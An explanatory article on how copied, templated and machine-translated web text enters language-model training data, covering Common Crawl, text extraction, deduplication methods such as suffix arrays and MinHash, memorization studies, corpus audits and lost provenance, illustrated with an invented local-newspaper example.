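# Copied, templated and machine-translated web pages in AI training data, and their effect on what models know

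## How web pages become training text, and where copies enter

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, where a lot of writing appears more than once. News sites reprint one another's stories, software fills thousands of pages from a single template, and the same menus and notices surround every article on a site. Developers remove many of these copies before training, a step they call deduplication. The copies that remain affect which passages a model can recite and which facts it gets right.

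Suppose the *Ostley Courier*, an invented small-town newspaper, reports on its website that Ostley Bridge will close on 3 March for eleven months of repairs. Before a model can learn from the article, someone has to collect the page, separate the article from the rest of the page and decide to keep it.

### Common Crawl

A crawler is a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. AI companies run their own crawlers, but most open training corpora (collections of text) begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived billions of pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. It publishes a new snapshot roughly every month, and the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages.

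*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them (64%) had used a filtered version of the Common Crawl archive. The true count may be higher, because some developers, including OpenAI with GPT-4, disclosed nothing about their training data. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descended.

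Whether the *Courier*'s article gets into a snapshot depends largely on how well other sites link to the newspaper. Common Crawl scores each web domain by its harmonic centrality, which is the sum, over all other domains, of one divided by the number of links it takes to get from that domain to the one being scored. Domains with higher scores get more of their pages into the snapshot, and pages that the crawler has not fetched recently, or ever, get extra priority. No site is included in full, not even Wikipedia. Publishers can also block the crawler, as The New York Times and Facebook have done, but an article can still get in through a reprint on another site.

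Well-linked domains score high every time, so the crawler keeps going back to them. In 2024 Baack estimated that the crawler had already fetched about half of the pages in each snapshot on earlier rounds. That share now looks larger, since only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 snapshot came from addresses new to the archive (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). A developer who pools many snapshots may therefore collect the bridge article several times from a single address.

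Most of the copying in a web crawl becomes visible only after a developer has reduced each page to its text. In statistics that run to late 2024, Common Crawl compared digital fingerprints of the pages in different monthly snapshots and found an overlap on the order of 1%, about the size of the measurement error. But each fingerprint covers the whole file that the server sent, so a new advertisement or a changed date alters it even if the article is word for word the same. Even small overlaps also add up across a hundred snapshots.

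### From HTML to plain text

A page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. The HTML for the bridge article also contains a menu, a cookie notice, links to other stories and a prompt to share on social media. Engineers call this repeated surrounding text boilerplate and strip it out with programs called extractors. One extractor, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each one by features such as its length, how much of it is links, and how often very common words appear. Any such rule will sometimes leave a sharing prompt attached to the article or remove a table that belonged to it.

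Common Crawl also offers a ready-made plain-text version of its pages. Google's C4 corpus and several others used it, but most newer projects run their own extractor, according to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports avoiding the ready-made text for a Turkish model because it contained leftover menu text. The extraction method greatly affects how much text remains. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), simply deleting the code left about 100 billion tokens per snapshot, while the extractor trafilatura left 45 billion. Extractors also discard some good material, so not all of the missing 55 billion tokens were junk.

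The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. Li and colleagues ran the same pages through three extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. The *Courier*'s article could therefore be in one corpus and absent from another just because the two used different extractors.

### Filtering and deduplication

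The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its training data, gives the count after each further step in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the model family of that name. It started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024. Its filters dropped spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and everything a language classifier did not recognize as English.

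| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After spam, length, language and similar filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |

The filters took out the most documents, but two-thirds of what they let through turned out to be surplus exact copies.

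An exact duplicate matches another text word for word, as when two websites both carry the sentence "Ostley Bridge will close on 3 March for eleven months." A near-duplicate shares most of its wording with another text but differs in a few places, as in "Harl Bridge will close on 9 May for eleven months." A semantic duplicate gives the same information in different words or another language, as in "Drivers in Ostley lose their river crossing from early March until the following February."

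Software finds exact and near-duplicates by comparing fingerprints and shared phrases. These methods miss semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning but may share few phrases, and the Olmo 3 pipeline has no step for finding them. Practice elsewhere looks similar. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes exact copies, then looks for texts with similar wording, then counts the edits needed to turn one into another.

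The Olmo 3 procedure kept the version with the latest crawl date from each group of near-duplicates. If the crawler reached a copying site after it reached the *Courier*, the copy replaces the original. The step that removed repeated passages looked for stretches of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words. It also removed short text between two such stretches, but it would miss a one-line sharing prompt alone at the end of an article.

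The laboratory then scored the remaining documents for quality and deliberately reintroduced some repetition, allowing the best ones to appear up to seven times. Common Crawl text made up 76.1% of the final pretraining mix. Finally, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. "Bridge" is probably a single token and "Ostley" two or three. The model usually receives only these tokens, with no label to show whether a sentence came from the newspaper or from a site that copied it.

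### Where the copies come from

Repeated crawling is the simplest source of copies. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a project extracted 786 million documents from successive crawls of German academic websites and found only 111 million distinct texts among them, an average of seven copies of each.

Copies are also common within a single snapshot, and repeated visits over the months cannot explain those. The Portuguese project lost 40% of its remaining pages when it removed near-duplicates within each snapshot separately. These copies exist on the web itself, and the bridge article could acquire them in several ways.

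Syndication is the oldest source of copies. A news agency takes the *Courier*'s story and forty other papers print it, each under its own header. Aggregator pages, which software assembles from text on other sites, might lift the opening paragraph and place it among thirty others about roadworks. A traffic site might generate a page from a template for every bridge in the country, so that "Is Ostley Bridge open today?" differs from the other pages only in the bridge's name. Other sites build pages around keywords, stringing together phrases that people type into search engines. Machine translation can put the article into twenty languages, and each version is then a semantic duplicate, so comparing the wording won't match it to the original. The newspaper's invitation to subscribe also appears under every article it has published, and it can enter the corpus wherever an extractor fails to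 remove it.

### What a model does with repeated text

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, and the penalties are summed over the whole corpus. Predicting a sentence better therefore lowers the total penalty *k* times as much if the sentence occurs *k* times as it would if the sentence occurred once.

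Suppose the words "Ostley Bridge will close on" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "3 March" 90 times and "5 March" 10 times. The total penalty is smallest when the model gives 3 March a probability of 0.9 and 5 March a probability of 0.1. Real models only approximate this, because they have limited capacity and also draw on similar sentences elsewhere. The calculation is the same whether 90 reporters each checked the date or one reporter wrote the story and 89 pages reprinted it.

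Researchers say that a model knows the date if it answers correctly when the question is worded in a way it did not meet in training. A model that recites the *Courier*'s sentence on cue has memorized it, but may still be unable to answer the question. An exposure is any occurrence of the fact in the training text, whatever the wording. A model's belief is whichever of two competing answers it gives the higher probability, and the term does not imply conviction. For example, a model that gives March a probability of 0.6 and May 0.2 believes March.

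Web pages can also reach a model through retrieval, which is separate from training. Many chatbots can search the web while they answer, and the software gives the fetched pages to the model as extra text without changing the model itself. Retrieval can find an article about the bridge on the day it appears, whereas a model trained only on the Olmo 3 web data has no training text newer than December 2024. A single page that ranks high in a search can determine a retrieved answer, but one page among billions has very little influence in training unless it has been copied many times. To find out what a model has learned in training, a tester has to turn search off.

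### How much of the web machines now write

Since late 2022, language models have also written or edited a growing amount of the text on the web, some of which restates what other pages already say. The most recent measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It is 27.5% on the least-linked domains and 11.6% on the most central ones.

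The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which 58% of the pages in those snapshots had. They sampled well-linked and obscure domains separately and weighted the results to represent the full set of pages. One AI-text detector scored every page, and a second, which works on a different principle, scored the English pages.

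Such detectors are unreliable, so much of the work went into measuring their errors. Hardly any machine-written text was online before 2022, so any flag on a page from those years can be treated as a false alarm. Text known to come from AI showed how much the detectors miss. A statistical model then used both error rates to correct the raw counts. The corrected counts are least reliable outside English, where the only detector used caught just 36% of the machine-written samples.

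In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. A month later, Visokay and colleagues, using the same main detector, estimated 32.8% for pages only in English. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for AI text the detector misses, but that explains only a little of the gap. The detector misses about a quarter of fully machine-written English samples, and if it misses the same share of web pages, the corrected figure would be 13 or 14%.

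The rest of the difference probably comes from what text each team gave the detector and how sensitively they set it. Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, ran it on each page's body text with no minimum length, according to its method notes. Very short pages therefore counted, and menus and notices could dilute the text of longer ones. For pages with a substantial main text, 24% is the better estimate, and 10% is closer to a minimum for English pages of every kind.

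Neither figure measures the share of machine-written text in a training corpus, because corpora pool many years of snapshots and their filters remove most pages. The growth rate that Visokay and colleagues report implies a share of roughly 11% in January 2025, just after the Olmo 3 web data ends, and far less in the older snapshots that make up most of that data.

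## The C4 corpus: one sentence repeated 61,036 times

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google researchers took from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and deduplicated before release. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that a search with more sensitive methods still found one 61-word passage about wedding ideas 61,036 times.

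The passage starts mid-sentence with "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements" and continues, "We'd be honored if you can apply some or all of these design". Software probably assembled it, since a word seems to be missing after "the current trends in the field of", as if a template had a keyword slot that was never filled. Lee and colleagues did not trace the pages it came from, though later audits examined the sources of C4's text.

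### Why the first deduplication missed it

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, lists the rules used to clean the corpus. The researchers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. They report that they removed copies by discarding all but one of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once.

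The code they released compares whole lines instead, and a line of web text is usually a paragraph. The copy of the code in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* puts each line into lower case and computes its hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one letter does. It then groups the pages that share a hash, keeps the line on one of them and deletes it from the others.

This removes a notice on its own line. But suppose one page has the line "Plan your beach wedding by combining fantastic ideas..." and another has "Choose your table settings by combining fantastic ideas...". The two lines have different hashes, so both stay, even if the next 60 words are the same. The wedding passage almost certainly stayed in for a similar reason, because it begins mid-sentence and must have had other words in front of it. The three-sentence rule would probably have missed it too, since it contains only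 one complete sentence.

### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

Such repeated passages can start and stop anywhere. Comparing every position in the corpus with every other to find them would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it.

Their example is the word "banana", which has six suffixes, one starting at each letter: "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". Sorting them alphabetically and writing down where each one starts gives the suffix array (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3).

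| Starting position | Suffix, in alphabetical order | Opening letters shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | none |
| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbors in the list. Here the longest match is "ana", which starts at positions 2 and 4 in "banana".

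The procedure for C4 is the same, but at a much larger scale. The program joins all the pages into one sequence, builds the suffix array and scans it for neighboring entries that share at least 50 tokens. All 61,036 copies of the wedding passage are consecutive in the array. When two pages share a passage of at least 50 tokens, the program deletes it from one of them and keeps the rest of the page. Building the array for C4 took just under 12 hours on a single 96-core machine, and the deletion took less than another hour.

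The 50-token threshold was cautious. Short repeats are normal in language, and most stretches of fewer than ten tokens in these corpora appear somewhere else. Matches longer than ten tokens are much rarer. Lee and colleagues read a sample of 25-token matches, found none that looked like a coincidence, and then doubled that length to set the threshold.

### Finding near-duplicate pages with MinHash

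A suffix array is less useful when small changes are scattered through a page, because each change interrupts the match. For those pages, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how much wording two pages share. Andrei Broder published the method in 1997.

The program first lists every run of five consecutive words on each page. The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of runs that appear on both, divided by the number that appear on at least one. It is 1 for identical pages and 0 for pages with no run in common.

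The invented traffic site generates a page for every bridge in the country. A 300-word page contains 296 runs of five words. If the pages for Harl Bridge and Ostley Bridge differ in six words, spaced well apart, each change breaks five runs. The pages then share 266 of their 326 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.82. A seventh change lowers it to 0.79. Similarity falls much faster in short texts. "Ostley Bridge will close on 3 March for eleven months" and "Harl Bridge will close on 9 May for eleven months" have no five-word run in common, although most of their words are the same.

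C4 contains about 67 quadrillion possible pairs of pages, too many to compare directly. MinHash uses a hash function to turn each five-word run into an effectively random number, then keeps only the smallest number for each page. Every distinct run on either page is equally likely to have the smallest number. If that run is on both pages, both keep the same number; otherwise they keep different numbers. The chance that the two pages agree therefore equals their Jaccard similarity, *s*.

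One such test says very little, so the program repeats it with 9,000 different hash functions and sorts the results into 450 groups of 20. It treats two pages as a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. The chance that a given group agrees is *s*^20, so the chance that it does not is 1 − *s*^20. The chance that at least one of the 450 agrees is

1 − (1 − *s*^20)^450

| Jaccard similarity *s* | Chance that a given group agrees | Chance of a possible match |
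|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.0115 | 0.995 |

Because of the groups of 20, a small difference in similarity greatly changes the chance that two pages match. Pages with a similarity of 0.6 rarely match, while those at 0.8 match about 199 times in 200.

The program then computes the actual Jaccard similarity of each possible match, followed by its edit similarity. To get the edit similarity, it divides the number of tokens that would have to change to turn one page into the other by the length of the longer page, then subtracts the result from one. Pairs that score above 0.8 on both measures count as near-duplicates. Finally, the program groups matching pages into clusters, adding a page to a cluster if it matches any page already in it.

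### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to C4 and three other corpora. RealNews contains news articles from Common Crawl, and LM1B contains single sentences from news commentary. From Wiki-40B, they used only the English Wikipedia text.

| Corpus | Near-duplicates, share of examples | Repeated passages, share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
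| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

LM1B has few repeated passages because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. In C4 the two methods mostly found the same material. Of the pages that MinHash flagged, 77% also contained a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens.

Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4, 1.8 million of them, contained only two pages. But 280 clusters had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933.

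Much of the near-duplicate text came from templates. One C4 page advertises "affordable and convenient holiday flights" from Canada and a flight from Halifax to Basel. Another has the same text for the USA and a flight from Maui to Dubrovnik. Only the places, airport codes, a month and the number of flights per week differ. Other templates advertised parking near a named restaurant, compared prices for a medical procedure at a named hospital, or listed the date a film arrived on Netflix. One notice about desktop wallpaper appeared 40,340 times. On some sites, every page in C4 had a near-duplicate, including all 1,786 pages from keywordsking.com.

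In the news corpora, the usual cause of duplication was syndication. LM1B contains two sentences that are identical except that one opens "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and the other "(AP) - New York officials say". RealNews contains a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia twice, once with a photo caption on top. RealNews's makers had removed an article only if its first 100 characters matched those of another, so a caption or a different dateline was enough to keep a copy in. C4's line hashes have a similar weakness, in that a small difference can hide a long stretch of identical text.

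### What removing the copies did to the models

Lee and colleagues then trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They trained one on C4 as released, one on C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one on C4 without repeated passages, going through each corpus about twice.

Each model generated 100,000 texts. A token counted as copied if it belonged to a stretch of 50 tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. In some runs the model had no prompt, and in others it continued the first 32 tokens of a page from the training set. The table gives the share of copied tokens after the models had trained on the corpus once.

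| Starting point | C4 as released | Near-duplicates removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Training page with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training page without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |

With no starting text, deduplication cut copying by a factor of ten or more. The third row suggests that the gain came from the repeated pages, because even the model trained without deduplication copied very little when it started from a unique page. The two deduplicated models still copied far more when they started from a page that had duplicates in the original corpus, and Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

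Much of the text the original model reproduced was advertising, including a home-repair company's sales pitch that occurred 5,497 times in C4. GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on a different corpus called the Pile, also reproduced its training text. More than 5% of the tokens it generated came from 50-token stretches of the Pile.

Removing duplicates did not make the models worse at prediction, which Lee and colleagues measured by perplexity (held-out loss on a different scale, so lower is better). On C4 pages with no near-duplicate in the corpus, the smaller comparison models did about equally well whichever of the three versions they were trained on. Removing repeated passages lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost three points, while repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about one. The model trained on the original C4 did better on held-out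 pages that had near-duplicates in the training set, where memorization helps.

That advantage makes models look better than they are. The code that built C4 puts about one page in every thousand into a validation set, which developers use for testing, so the wedding passage appears there 61 times. Near-duplicates of 4.6% of C4's validation pages and 14.35% of RealNews's were in their training sets. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 21.77 on that corpus's official test set, 10.11 on the test sentences with near-duplicates in training, and 23.58 on the unique ones.

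Lee and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on deduplicated data can recall as many facts as one trained on the original data, and they point out that answering questions from memory may depend on some repetition. They also warn that deduplication could delete the line crediting a source but keep the text it credits, because such lines often appear on many pages. Developers of later corpora have disagreed about how many copies to keep.

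### How memorization grows with the number of copies

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of copies affects what a model writes on its own. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared. The models wrote a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, although ten times as often would be proportional. They almost never reproduced a sequence that occurred once.

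They also ran two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. In a million generated texts, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data. The model trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Evidence of this kind does not isolate the effect of repetition, because text that occurs thousands of times on the web also differs in other ways from text that occurs once. An advertisement, for example, may be easy to memorize because it is formulaic as well as because it is common. Later researchers addressed this by inserting a set number of copies of each chosen text into a corpus and training a model from scratch.

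In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times. Memorization rose with the number of copies, and the larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the smaller one did. The same number of copies led to less memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The finished model had not memorized the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

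The newest experiment on copy number in pretraining is *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026). The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that each occurred between 1 and 128 times. A 32-token passage passed the test if the model, given the 100 tokens before it, assigned it a probability of at least 0.1%. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages that passed by a roughly similar amount, until the share leveled off. Only 3,279 passages passed, about 1% of those tested. A second model, trained on a format that moves a span from the middle of a text to its end, memorized less at low copy numbers, but its share rose more steadily and overtook the first model's at 128 copies.

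Kandpal and colleagues found a thousandfold jump, which is steeper than a logarithmic curve, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. Von Arx and Dieudonné gave the model the start of each passage, while Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model wrote a passage unprompted. To do that, a model has to begin the passage as well as finish it, and extra copies make both more likely.

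*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) suggests why models memorize many passages only through repetition. The researchers studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published versions saved throughout training. For each saved version, they simulated a training step and calculated whether it would make a given passage easier or harder to predict. When a memorized passage had more than five copies, the rest of the training text tended to undo what the model had learned, so new copies had to keep restoring it. When it had five or fewer, the other text had almost no effect on average, and the model retained what it had learned. The comparison covered only 32 passages of each kind.

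Copy number also matters after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In the most recent study, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, with 1 to 50 copies of each, and then tried to get the models to reproduce them. Two models reproduced at least half of the strings that had ten copies. A third reached that level only at 50 copies, and the fourth, VaultGemma, never did. Google had pretrained VaultGemma with a method that limits how much any single piece of text can affect the model. All four models went through the set of about 83,000 examples three times, so they processed each string with ten copies 30 times. The same number of copies in a web corpus of billions of pages would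 have a much weaker effect.

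## Audits of open corpora: where the text came from

Anyone can download an open corpus and examine it. Since 2021 several research groups have checked which websites supplied the text, how many documents are copies and what record of their origin survives. Outsiders cannot do the same for the private data behind models such as GPT-4.

### C4 by website

Lee and colleagues counted the copies in C4 but did not trace where they came from. Few people could have done so at the time, because C4's makers had published only the code for building the corpus, and running it cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues put a finished version online and examined where its pages came from.

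Patents.google.com supplied more of C4's text than any other site. Its 90,671 patents make up only about one in 4,000 of C4's pages, but patents are long. Most came from the United States patent office. Another 9,588 (10.6%) came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, mainly those of Japan, China and South Korea, and Google machine-translates such patents into English. Some of the 9,588 may be human translations, since many offices also let applicants submit one. But the count leaves out 6,737 patents from the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization, which accept several languages, and some of those are machine translations.

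Many older patents existed only on paper, and software turned scans of them into text, misspelling some words and skipping others. For some foreign patents, a translation program then worked from this text, errors included.

To estimate the age of the text, the researchers took a million addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, had first saved each one. The archive had saved about 65% of them, and 92% of those were first saved in 2011 or later. For a copied article, this method dates the copy's address, which can be years newer than the article. In a separate sample of 175,000 addresses, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many, although websites often use servers outside their own country.

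C4's filters also affected whose writing was included. One filter deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Using a dialect classifier, Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the deleted pages they sampled were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

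### Duplicate counts in ten corpora

In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues ran the same 16 analyses on ten English corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. To count exact duplicates, they hashed every document and looked for repeated hashes. C4 had no exact duplicates, as its makers had intended. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, about half of the documents had at least one exact copy.

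A figure like "half are duplicates" counts every copy of a repeated text, including the one a developer would keep. In the Pile, for example, 139 million of 211 million documents had an exact copy, but they contained only 64.6 million distinct texts. Keeping one copy of each would remove about 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus. The Pile's makers repeated some sources on purpose. The same calculation gives 39% for LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions.

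The most repeated documents were mostly boilerplate. OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, contained 1.8 million copies of a notice about registering to log in. The most common document in RedPajama, with 213,900 copies, was a template for a plant-name record in which the "Published in" field held only "null".

Hashes miss near-duplicates, so Elazar and colleagues also counted the documents of each length. The counts should change smoothly with length, so a spike at a single length suggests a template. In C4, they traced spikes to pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each for a different number, and to pages that shuffled the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

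Copies can also return when developers combine corpora that are already deduplicated. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, mostly from two web corpora, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. The makers of each had removed duplicates within it, but nobody compared the two, so a page in both stayed in the training data twice.

### Audits from 2026

Newer audits have looked beyond English. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Chinese Common Crawl snapshots, one per year from 2021 to 2026. Reading terabytes of text would have taken months, so they sampled a small part of each corpus and built a tokenizer from it. Tokenizers turn frequent strings into single tokens, so a phrase that spam sites repeat often enough gets its own token. A language model then used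 web search results to sort the tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution: pornography, gambling, gaming, video sites and meaningless fragments.

The polluted share ranged from 0.50% in WuDao to 83.38% in the Chinese part of OSCAR. The five cleanest corpora, all below 1%, relied on trusted sources, Chinese-specific collection or quality filters. In the Common Crawl snapshots, the share was 35% in 2021 and 80% in 2026, and it varied widely in between.

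These percentages cover only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, not all of the text. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, and spam is most likely to create long tokens. The categories are also broad enough that the name of a popular video game counts as pollution. The comparison between corpora is more informative than any single figure, and it suggests that most of the junk in the raw crawl can be filtered out.

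A corpus can also contain a large source of junk that deduplication does not remove. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a Hugging Face corpus that covers more than a thousand languages. They gave an AI agent search tools and asked it to find systematic defects, without telling it which ones to look for. The agent could read up to 300 of the 26.5 million documents in full, and could count and group the whole set by web address, date and other metadata. For each defect, it had to write a rule to select the affected pages. A native speaker then judged a sample of those pages without knowing which rule had selected them.

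In all three runs the agent found a content farm, a network of sites that software fills with text, spread over 2,851 free subdomains of Google's Firebase hosting service. The farm's 1,408,437 pages made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. In one snapshot from early 2023, they made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled farm pages to be junk or not Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 pages drawn at random.

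FineWeb2's makers had searched for near-duplicates with MinHash, but almost every page on the farm was in a cluster of its own because the wording changed from page to page. The rule that catches the farm uses only web addresses, and FineWeb2 stores the address of every document, so a developer can remove the farm with that one rule. Checking a random sample is simpler and would also have found the farm, since 300 random pages would include about 16 from it, and the same AI model did spot it in a random sample.

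### How a repost destroys provenance

A text's provenance is the record of where it came from, who wrote it and when. The web address stored with a text is part of that record, but it identifies the page that the crawler fetched, which may be a copy.

Suppose the *Ostley Courier* publishes a report by Dana Pell on 14 January, saying that engineers found cracks in 14 of Ostley Bridge's cables. Nineteen other sites reprint it. Five of the twenty pages look like this:

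| Page | Author shown | Date shown | Credit to the *Courier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ostley Courier* | Dana Pell | 14 January | Original |
| News agency | Agency staff | 15 January | "first reported by the *Ostley Courier*" |
| Regional newspaper | Agency staff | 16 January | None |
| Aggregator page | Admin | 2 February | None |
| Machine-translated copy | None | None | None |

The regional newspaper copied the agency's text and cut the last line to save space. The aggregator copied the newspaper, and the translation site copied the aggregator. Once one site has dropped Pell's name, the sites that copy from it can't restore it.

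A corpus that includes all twenty pages has twenty addresses and several dates and bylines. Someone who searches it for the cracked cables will find what looks like wide agreement, although only Pell spoke to the engineers. Suppose Pell misheard, and the number was 4, not 14. The *Courier* corrects its page, but the other nineteen sites do not. A model that matched the frequencies in this corpus would give 14 a probability of 0.95.

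Deduplication would remove most of these pages, but it might keep a copy instead of the original. Olmo 3's rule is to keep the most recently crawled page, which could be the aggregator's. The corpus would then attribute the story to "Admin" and date it to February.

Shared wording can help trace reposted text to its source. Twenty reporters working separately would not write the same 60 words, so identical passages point to a common origin, and the earliest date suggests which page it was. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) presents a search index built for this kind of work, covering 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026. The researchers kept duplicates so that users can look up any phrase and see which outlets carried it and when.

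Even there, about a quarter of the articles have no author's name. Also, the earliest copy in the archive may not be the original. The number of articles per month dropped from mid-2023, around the time that many publishers began to block Common Crawl's crawler. If the *Courier* had blocked the crawler too, the agency would look like the source.

Datasets lose their history in a similar way when people repackage them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. A dataset's licence states what others may do with it, such as whether a company may use it in a product. For each dataset, the researchers gathered every licence reported on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, then looked for one that the dataset's own authors had applied to the data rather than the accompanying code. If they found several, they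 used the strictest terms.

The hosting sites listed no licence for 72% of the datasets. Tracing the datasets back to their authors cut that share to 30%. Of the Hugging Face licence listings the team checked, 66% were in a different category from the licence the authors had chosen, often with looser terms. Pages in a web crawl are harder to trace, because they often lack the identifiable authors and descriptive papers that fine-tuning datasets usually have.

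### Matching a model's output to its training text

When a developer releases a model's full training data, users can also search it for the same words the model has written. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

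The program relies on a suffix array, the list of text positions that Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each position. For each word in the response, the program looks up the text from that word to the end of the response. The list will almost never contain the complete string, but the entry that shares the longest opening with it must be next to where it would have been, so a single lookup finds the longest match from that word. The program discards matches that run across the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.

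Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases. To find the more distinctive ones, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match, which gives a low number if the match is long or contains rare words. It keeps the lowest-scoring matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the response. In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool listed training documents containing the same words. Most documents from the web come with a link to the original page.

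A match proves that the same words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the document on the screen. Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the results as causes of the model's answer or as evidence supporting it. The most direct way to test whether a document caused an answer would be to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changed. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, but they take too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

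A match also does not show that a statement is true or where it was first published. All twenty pages about the cracked cables would match the same sentence. When there are more than ten matches, the tool chooses ten at random, so the *Courier*'s page would have a one-in-two chance of appearing for a given phrase, if deduplication had left it in the corpus. Finding no match proves little, because a model can state a fact in wording that no training document contains.

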